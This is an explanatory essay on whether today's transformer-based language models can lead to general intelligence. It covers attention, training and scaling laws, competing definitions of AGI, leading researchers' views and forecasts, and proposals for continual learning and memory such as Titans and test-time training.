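# Whether today's AI architectures can lead to general intelligence, and what that means for forecasts

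## What an architecture is and what the dispute is about

The architecture of a neural network is the fixed design that determines which operations it applies, in what order, and what it can store. Nearly all leading AI systems of 2026 share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most are large language models (LLMs), very large networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to make them useful. Even the people who build them disagree about whether such systems can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn and do any intellectual task a person can. Some expect ordinary improvement to be enough. Others think that a few parts are missing, or that the whole approach will have to be replaced. The answer affects how soon and how suddenly AGI might arrive.

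The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All of these descend from the transformer, though the companies differ in how much they disclose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a model of the previous generation as "transformer-based", and GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". One of the newest models may depart from the transformer in a way its developer hasn't disclosed, but there is no public evidence of this.

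### How a transformer works

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate English into German. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the paper's standard model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. Newer models treat pictures and sound in much the same way. According to *Gemma 4 31B*, one version of Google's open model Gemma 4 feeds image patches and audio into the same network as the text.

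Attention is a weighted look-up over the tokens in the text. From each token's vector the network computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token within reach, which gives one score for each. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In symbols:

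$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the updated vector consists mostly of the first token's value. In "the cup fell and it broke", the query for "it" can match the key for "cup", which adds information about the cup to the vector for "it". The model learns to make these matches during training, without anyone programming them.

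Each layer of the network runs several such look-ups in parallel (eight in the 2017 model) and then passes each token's vector separately through the layer's own small network. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so later layers work on vectors that already mix information from across the text. Vaswani and colleagues' network had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with six layers in each. Most LLMs keep only the decoder, in which each token's look-ups cover only itself and earlier tokens.

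After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one.

The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which read a text in order and compress what came before into a running state. A recurrent network needs $n$ sequential steps for $n$ tokens, and information from the first token has to be preserved through all of them to reach the last. An attention layer connects any two tokens directly and, during training, handles all positions at once, which suits modern chips well, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

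The computation this requires is one reason a model has a limited context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account. Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to a million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the same figure for Anthropic's leading model. A million tokens is several long novels, but much less than a person takes in over a year at a job. The other limit is that the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in ordinary use once training ends. (These are different from the attention weights above, which the network computes afresh for each text.) A model can make good use of what is in its context window, but the network retains nothing of a conversation that has dropped out of it. Models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience after training without losing earlier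 skills.

### How developers train one

Training begins with random weights and a great deal of text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program measures the error against the token that actually follows:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A confident wrong prediction costs a lot, a confident right one almost nothing. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight slightly in the helpful direction. This procedure is gradient descent, and developers repeat it over trillions of tokens. To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment well, a network has to pick up something about chemistry or law (how much is part of the dispute).

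After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on example instructions paired with good responses, and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training stage that has grown most in importance since 2024, uses tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that ended in a correct answer. Google DeepMind lists problem-solving and theorem-proving data among the material for this kind of training for Gemini 3 Pro. Because no human has to demonstrate the method, the common description of an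 LLM as an imitator of human text fits the first stage much better than this one.

The same training made chain of thought far more effective. A chain of thought is text that the model generates before its answer and that stays in its context window. A transformer applies the same number of layers to each token whether the question is easy or hard, so a longer chain allows more computation on a harder problem by adding passes through the network.

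### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in this method comes from scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a widely used version in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and training data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly $6ND$.

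For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 1.94. Ten times as many of each takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the error to about 1.81, which removes around half of the distance to the floor. Progress along the curve is slow and expensive, but its predictability has made companies willing to pay for very large training runs.

$L$ measures only error in predicting text, so we can't use the formula to predict whether a drop of 0.13 would let a model run a laboratory. The constants also apply only to one architecture and one mixture of data. A better architecture would shift the curve or, more interestingly, steepen it.

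### Architecture, training and tools

"LLMs cannot do it" can be a claim about at least three things: the architecture, the training, or the software around the model. Training here means the objective (what counts as error or reward) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response). The software, often called a harness, lets the model search the web, run code, keep files or call copies of itself. Researchers call the architecture, objective and learning rule together a paradigm, so a new paradigm changes more than a new architecture does.

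The complaint that LLMs cannot learn on the job can be about the architecture, the learning rule, or the tools. As a claim about architecture, it means the network has nowhere to store a lasting memory. As a claim about the learning rule, it means gradient descent cannot add a skill from a few examples without damaging older skills. As a claim about tools, it means only that the model lacks a good enough way to save and look up notes. A programmer might quickly solve the notes problem, but that would not address the other two claims.

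The parts can vary separately, at least to a degree. According to NVIDIA, DiffusionGemma builds on a Gemma 4 model but generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, using a process called diffusion to refine each block as a whole. The objection that LLMs commit to one word after another is therefore about a way of generating text, which developers can change while keeping most of the transformer. But published results often combine the effects of several parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that web tasks went 1.9 times as fast as with the previous model. That figure reflects both the new model and an update to Codex, the harness that runs it, so the gain may not come entirely from the network.

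### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), like architecture, is loosely defined. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since, and a system can meet one while falling well short of another.

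OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so a transformer with fixed weights and a very good harness could satisfy it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the word had become a marketing term. That seems a little harsh, but Brockman's statement can't settle much about whether the model is AGI, since he left that judgment to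 users.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a psychological definition, which sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychometric tests to measure ten broad abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though these results are more than a year old. The models were strong on knowledge but very weak on long-term memory storage, and that unevenness matters more here than the total scores. An economic test lets an employer work around the memory weakness, but the psychological definition treats it as a missing piece of intelligence, which gives anyone who adopts it a reason to think that the architecture or the learning rule must change.

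Other definitions concern learning itself. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent $\pi$ by its performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Nobody can compute this sum, so it serves as an ideal rather than a test. François Chollet argued in 2019 for efficiency as the measure: how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. By that standard a network that needs trillions of tokens to become competent starts at a disadvantage, however impressive the result. Yet OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the series that Chollet began. Either the training has produced an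 efficient learner, or the test fails to capture what Chollet meant.

### How much might have to change

The positions in the dispute fall into four groups, ordered by how much of the present method they retain.

1. Ordinary refinement is enough. Developers keep the transformer, text prediction and reinforcement learning, and improve each with more compute, better data and many small changes of design.
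2. A few additions are needed. The LLM remains the core of the system, but it lacks one or more important parts, such as a lasting memory or a way to keep learning after release.
3. Another kind of deep learning system has to replace the LLM. Layered networks and gradient descent stay. The central component becomes something else, for instance a network that learns a world model, meaning an internal model of how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.
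4. The key learning algorithm is still undiscovered. Deep learning as a whole learns in the wrong way, or far too inefficiently, and AGI waits for a method that no one has yet found.

Gemma 4 shows how much engineers can refine the 2017 transformer while keeping it recognisable. *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version in which 25 of the 30 layers restrict attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. Each layer also contains 128 small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights per token.

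The boundaries are less clear than the numbering suggests. Some hybrid architectures replace most of their attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a fixed-size memory forward instead of accessing every earlier token. This changes the architecture more than adding a memory store does, but it can leave the objective and the learning rule unchanged. It belongs near the top of the list because the list is ordered by how much each change alters the paradigm as a whole.

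Prominent researchers hold different positions on the scale. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* collects some of their remarks, without dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "one or two big innovations" might be needed, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic extrapolated from the rate of improvement and arrived at 2026 or 2027. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, was "pretty sure" that the transformer would not be the last architecture. His view is compatible with every position on the scale, because a better architecture may well come along even if the current one would have been enough.

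A more radical objection is that the scale measures the wrong thing. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that neither a single architectural advance nor more scaling can produce AGI by itself, because general intelligence also depends on other conditions. Bakshi uses evolutionary, legal and economic analysis to identify 23 of them. The argument depends on whether each condition is necessary, which, as Bakshi acknowledges, is hard to show from human intelligence, the only example available. Human intelligence developed among institutions and incentives, but it doesn't follow that a machine must meet the same conditions separately, since it could learn about them from the record people have left.

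## The view that current architectures are enough

Few researchers at the leading laboratories say that bigger models alone will produce AGI, but several think that ordinary improvements to the transformer, text prediction and reinforcement learning will get there or most of the way. Their confidence varies, and some of the people most associated with this view claim less than their reputation suggests.

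Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to holding the view outright. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he stood by his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It lists seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items related to numerical stability. Architecture is not on the list, except insofar as stability depends on it. His target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces people use. He thinks that what models learn in training, plus what they pick up within a long context, "may just be enough" to reach this target, though he isn't certain. He puts the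 chance of reaching it at 90% within ten years and roughly even within one to three.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a narrower claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that prediction error can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (the text-prediction stage) but does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Neither point implies that the transformer is sufficient. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

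A student asked Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the transformer paper who was then at OpenAI, whether pretraining followed by reinforcement learning could be enough. Kaiser (2025) answered, "In the big generality, maybe yes", in *Learning Powerful Models*, adding that it depends on how broadly one understands the recipe. The notes to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* describe him as very impressed by the current paradigm but unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do.

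### Falling prediction error

In 2020, two years before Hoffmann's version, Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published a set of scaling laws. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. The extrapolation argument is that a trend that has held through a factor of ten million will probably hold through the next factor of a hundred, and that since abilities have grown as error has fallen, they should keep growing.

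Pachocki expects prediction to lead to intelligence because predicting and compressing are equivalent. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, an ideal code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of a half takes one bit and an eighth takes three. Better predictions therefore make a smaller file. Once a network has learned spelling and grammar, most of the remaining reduction in size comes from knowing the subject matter.

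OpenAI measures this error on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to resolve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. The size of that drop gave no indication that models would become able to do research mathematics.

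Models with the same prediction error can also differ greatly in ability. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same error, near 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The difference arose after pretraining, when OpenAI made o1 a reasoning model by using reinforcement learning to train it to use a long chain of thought. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives o1 almost the same score on its own index, where models without this training improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about two and a half years of progress.

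Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so a straight line on a chart could reflect either speeding up or slowing down in the ability itself. Supporters can instead point out that each generation does things the last one could not. That claim is much safer, but it doesn't indicate how many more generations AGI would take.

Kaiser recalls an extrapolation that proved too pessimistic. Around the time of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models solved about 35% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The scaling curve implied that reaching 60% would take a model with hundreds of trillions of weights, and the internet did not hold enough text to train one. Researchers got past this by letting the same kind of network write out its reasoning before answering. The episode is good evidence for the transformer, but it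 casts doubt on extrapolation, because nothing in the curve indicated that such a method existed.

### One design for many kinds of data

Attention works on images and sound as well as text, and developers can extend it to anything they can cut into pieces and put in order, such as a robot's movements. Kaiser notes that transformers now underlie chatbots, image generators and much self-driving software. This range is attractive for a system that is supposed to handle any intellectual task, because engineers don't have to design a separate network for each ability and then work out how to connect them.

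But recurrent and state-space networks accept the same sequences, so this flexibility is no reason to prefer the transformer to them. It also doesn't follow that a model can learn a task from a reasonable amount of data just because someone can write the task as a sequence. Kaiser's example is the robotaxis of San Francisco, which in 2025 drove all over the city but would not take him across the bridge to Berkeley. A person with a fraction of their practice would manage it easily. (Caution on the operators' part may explain some of this, as Kaiser partly allows.)

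### Reinforcement learning as a second way to use compute

The main change in Amodei's view since 2023 is that he now thinks reinforcement learning scales as pretraining does. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that performance rises log-linearly with the length of training on a wide variety of tasks, not just mathematics contests. That means each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points to a model's score. If the first tenfold increase took a model from 40% to 50%, the next would take it to 60%.

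The early gains were large. On AIME, a hard contest for high-school students, Kaiser gives scores of about 13% for GPT-4o, 56% for o1-preview, 83% for o1 and over 90% for the best models of October 2025. The extra training used mathematics and coding problems, a tiny amount of material compared with the internet text used to train GPT-4o.

Broader measures show a similar change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributes the acceleration to those models. However, Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Such estimates are imprecise, so I wouldn't put much weight on the gap, but other improvements probably contributed.

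Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the progress that comes from pretraining from the progress that comes from elsewhere. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed level of prediction error rose 52% as fast as the overall frontier for such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the recent progress in these models came from outside pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

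There are two reasons to expect the second route to stop producing gains before AGI. The first is that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining, every token provides an error to learn from, whereas a pass-or-fail mark gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to many thousands of tokens. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, predicted that this sort of inefficiency would make further scaling of reinforcement learning help less than it had in 2025.

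The other problem, which seems to me more serious, is that someone or something has to judge the answers. Kaiser called this the key issue still holding the field back. A program can check a sum, but it can't check whether a joke told in a bar suited the people there. Amodei has a similar worry about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, which accounts for about five percentage points of his doubt about his ten-year forecast.

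Amodei expects training on a wider range of tasks to solve the problem. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and began to generalise. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same transition as developers move from contests to code to many other tasks. He says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, though he gave no figures. Kaiser thought that researchers still had to find a way to do reinforcement learning on arbitrary data. Both are sympathetic to current methods, but they disagree on this point, and much of the case for current architectures depends on which of them is right. Neither thinks the solution has to be a new architecture. Kaiser suspected that it lay in how a system learns its chains of thought,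 for instance in how training assigns credit to the steps that led to a good answer.

### Long contexts in place of lasting memory

A new employee spends months learning how a company works. Amodei argues that a model can do much of this learning by reading. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he says models learn and adapt well within a context of that size. A model that reads a whole codebase has most of what a new engineer would need months to absorb.

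Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to remember is already in the code. His video editors get better over six months by learning his taste and his audience's, and he has found no comparable way to improve a model. Amodei replied that an AI could study past edits, read viewers' comments and question the staff. This seems right for knowledge that has been recorded or can be put into words, but it is less convincing for skills that people learn only by trying, failing and adjusting.

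Patel also pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. Amodei called further growth an engineering problem: developers have to train on longer texts and fit the keys and values of every token in the chips' memory. That engineering is substantial, because if six months of experience took 100 million tokens, full attention would need 10,000 times as many comparisons as it does for one million. Sliding windows like those in Gemma 4 reduce the number of comparisons, but the layers that use them ignore most of the text. Amodei also sees a good chance that researchers will solve continual learning within a year or two, so he isn't relying on long contexts alone.

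### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods, chiefly search and learning, overtook those systems as computers got faster. Amodei regards this as basically the same hypothesis as his own. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious of proposals to fix LLMs with a hand-designed module for logic or planning.

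The lesson supports general methods that make good use of compute. The transformer is only one of these, and the lesson would support a more general method over it if someone invented one. Sutton himself doesn't conclude that LLMs are enough. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge through text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

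Patel put a practical form of this objection to Amodei, arguing that a system with the core of human learning would not need companies to build it special practice environments for Excel or a web browser. Amodei said the environments are meant to produce general skill and that nobody is trying to cover every program. He conceded that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of tokens when people don't. He suggested that pretraining does part of what evolution did for the brain, since a network starts from random weights and a baby does not. The analogy is reasonable but doesn't settle much, because evolution may have mainly given us a better way of learning, in which case Sutton is right about what is missing.

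### The hardware lottery and the local minimum

The transformer's success might also owe something to luck. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main ideas behind neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical on a large scale only decades later, when researchers moved them to graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that became famous for detecting cats, and a year later another group trained one of similar size on a few machines with graphics chips.

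Attention consists largely of big matrix multiplications, which AI chips do best, and engineers have spent years tuning chips and software to transformers. A design that needs other operations could learn more from each calculation and still do worse in practice, because it would run more slowly on current hardware.

Llion Jones, another co-author of the transformer paper and a co-founder of Sakana AI, has a related worry that researchers may be stuck in a local minimum. In gradient descent, this is a point where every small step makes the error worse, although a lower point exists further away. Transformers work so well that almost any new idea looks worse at first, so researchers go back to making small improvements. Much the same happened with recurrent networks, whose refinements lost most of their value when the transformer arrived. Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026)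 recounts that in January 2026 Jones called even the transformer an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one, and said that the real breakthroughs would need research without a plan.

One reply is that AI laboratories have strong reasons to look for a better architecture. *AGI, ASI, A*I* cites a remark by Demis Hassabis that half of Google DeepMind's effort goes to scaling and half to innovation, though some of that innovation presumably refines the transformer. Most rival designs also rely on matrix multiplication, so existing chips put them at less of a disadvantage than they otherwise might.

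A more basic reply is that an architecture can win by luck and still be good enough. Hooker and Jones give reasons to think that a better architecture exists, but those reasons don't show that the present one will fall short. They do count against inferring from the transformer's record that nothing could beat it, but supporters of the present architecture don't need that inference.

### What would count against the view

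Amodei has described how this view could fail. Models would master everything that can be checked, and many of those skills would carry over to other work, but some never would. Strong evidence of this would be several generations in which developers greatly increase both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and scores on checkable tasks keep rising, but performance on long, hard-to-check work stays flat. Experts in that work would have to judge the performance. It would also count against the view if a model with the full record of a six-month job in its context still performed like a newcomer. A rival architecture that learned faster would not refute the view, although developers might then stop caring whether it was true.

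Dates provide a weaker test. Amodei gave only about even odds that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years, so its absence in early 2029 would be a modest setback, though by 2036 it would be a serious one. In the meantime, supporters could respond to almost any failure by adding a technique and calling it ordinary refinement, which is roughly how reasoning models became part of the recipe. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand which changes would count as a departure from the recipe.

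## The view that a few additions are needed

Some of the best-known people in the field expect text prediction and reinforcement learning to remain useful but think current systems are missing something. Most of them want a model that keeps learning after its release. They disagree about how much of the transformer such a model would keep.

Demis Hassabis thinks that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Early in 2026 he told Big Technology that these might be continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows that store only what is important. He also saw plenty of room to improve existing techniques. In April he added more consistent reasoning to the list, since a model can solve a hard mathematics problem and then make mistakes in elementary logic.

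His forecast for AGI has since moved much earlier. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces it from five to ten years away (December 2025) to about 2030 (May 2026) to 2028 or 2029 (October 2026), and links the change partly to progress in agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he still defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so the earlier dates don't reflect a weaker definition. Unless he no longer thinks the gaps he listed must be closed first, he must expect researchers to close them very soon.

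Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he would bet there was "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that present methods will fall short, but that reads too much into the remark. Altman was answering a question about which undervalued area of AI might take off, and he added that models were finally smart enough to help with the search. Someone can expect a much better architecture without thinking that AGI depends on it. Memory is the addition Altman has asked for most clearly. In The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025), he looks forward to systems that remember "every detail of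 your entire life".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is harder to classify. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as doubting that everything would be transformed "if you just 100x the scale". In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, his main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has worse prospects than a talented student who practised for 100. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away, but declined to describe the principle he had in mind. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI might be about to show its first product. If the headline is right, his alternative is still some kind of language model.

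In 2024, Jerry Tworek thought that enough reinforcement learning would produce AGI in 2025, but he changed his mind while helping to scale it up at OpenAI. Test scores rose, but reliability outside the laboratory rose less. Researchers write training tasks for the abilities they want and then test on similar tasks, so progress in training almost guarantees better scores, but users bring vague problems in combinations that nobody prepared for. Tworek has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, summarises their plan as an architecture that contains its own way of learning, though it need not discard the transformer.

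### Why fixed weights are a problem

A model with fixed weights can only do a job as well as its training and context window allow. When it fails at something new, people at the laboratory collect examples of the failure, add data and train the next version. Tworek argues that the laboratory does the learning in this arrangement. That works well for fixing failures that many customers share, but badly for learning the habits of one office or a tool that came out last week.

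Patel, who puts more weight on this gap than almost anyone, explained in a June 2025 essay why written notes are a poor substitute. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, sending the pupil away at the first mistake, and giving the next pupil a page of instructions about what went wrong. No page would be good enough, because most of what a player learns consists of small adjustments that are never put into words. A model that starts each session by reading notes is in the same position as the next pupil. Patel guessed that AI would not learn on the job as easily as a person until 2032. In December 2025 he added that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, and that the human-level version could take another five to ten years.

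Long contexts do better than notes because they keep the original material. But coding tools eventually have to compress the context, and the model then works from a summary. Tworek does not count remembering only the last few dozen minutes as long-term learning. Training on a textbook stores what the book teaches in the weights, so the model can draw on the subject without looking anything up. If the textbook is only in the context window, the network has to search it again for every token it writes.

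The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on the new material it is given in use. Developers already do this in batches, called fine-tuning. Doing it continuously for each user is expensive, because one set of weights now serves millions of people and each user would need their own copy, or at least their own add-on weights. Fine-tuning also tends to need many examples where a person needs a few. New training also damages old skills, which is the oldest of these problems.

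### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two. It stopped getting the first set right almost as soon as training on the second began. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and its cause can be shown in a network with only two weights.

Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and weights of 1 and 1 do this perfectly. Its new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Gradient descent on the new task raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second has no effect on the new error. The network now outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity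 for both. Training didn't find those weights because the old task no longer contributed to the error.

Mixing old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay, prevents much of the damage to old skills, but it requires storing the old data and paying to process it again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each old skill depends on each weight and penalises changes to the important ones. These penalties accumulate with each new task, until few weights are free to change.

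Richard Sutton is much more confident than most that the problem is solvable. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units to fresh random values. The published evidence for it concerns a related fault. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly what a network with no hidden layers would manage. Continual backprop prevented the decline. That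 is a network losing its ability to learn new things, whereas forgetting is the loss of old ones, so "totally curable" goes well beyond the experiment. (Sutton also puts LLMs at only about a quarter of intelligence, which takes him outside the group that wants a few additions.)

### Memory that updates while the model runs

One family of designs divides the network in two. Most weights stay fixed after training, and a smaller part keeps changing as the model reads. In *Titans*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the end of 2024, the changing part is a small network $M$ that stores associations. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as in attention, and checks how well the memory can already produce the value from the key:

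$$\ell(M;x_t)=\lVert M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

If the error is small, the memory already holds this association and hardly changes. If it is large, the token was surprising, and the memory takes a larger step of gradient descent to absorb it:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

$S_t$ carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so the tokens just after a striking event also affect the memory. $\theta_t$ sets the size of the step, and $\alpha_t$ sets how fast old contents fade. The model computes these settings from each token and learns to choose them well during ordinary training. To recall something, it feeds a query into $M$ and uses the output.

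Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from the same group, extends the idea from one memory to a series of memories that update at different speeds. A fast block updates every few tokens and tracks the current text. Slower blocks update only after thousands of tokens, using the accumulated error, so a passing detail has little effect on them. In the group's test model, Hope, error signals go up from the fast levels to the slow ones, and the slow levels send down settings that shape how the fast ones learn, according to the newsletter *The Post-Transformer Era*.

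The researchers compared models of 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on a set of short language and common-sense tests was 52.3% for a modern transformer, 56.8% for Titans and 57.2% for Hope. The lead over the transformer is respectable for models of equal size, but Hope's extra memory levels raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above Titans. Such short tests also provide almost no evidence about learning over weeks. *The Post-Transformer Era* notes that the design has yet to be proven on a much larger model, and that nobody has solved the problem of deciding what to keep in long-term memory.

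Test-time training pursues the same goal by changing how the model learns. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues start with a transformer whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens. As the model reads a long document, it predicts each next token, measures its error and takes gradient steps on some of its own weights, as it would in training. After the text leaves the window, a compressed version of it remains in the weights. The original training simulates this process to find starting weights that improve after only a few steps.

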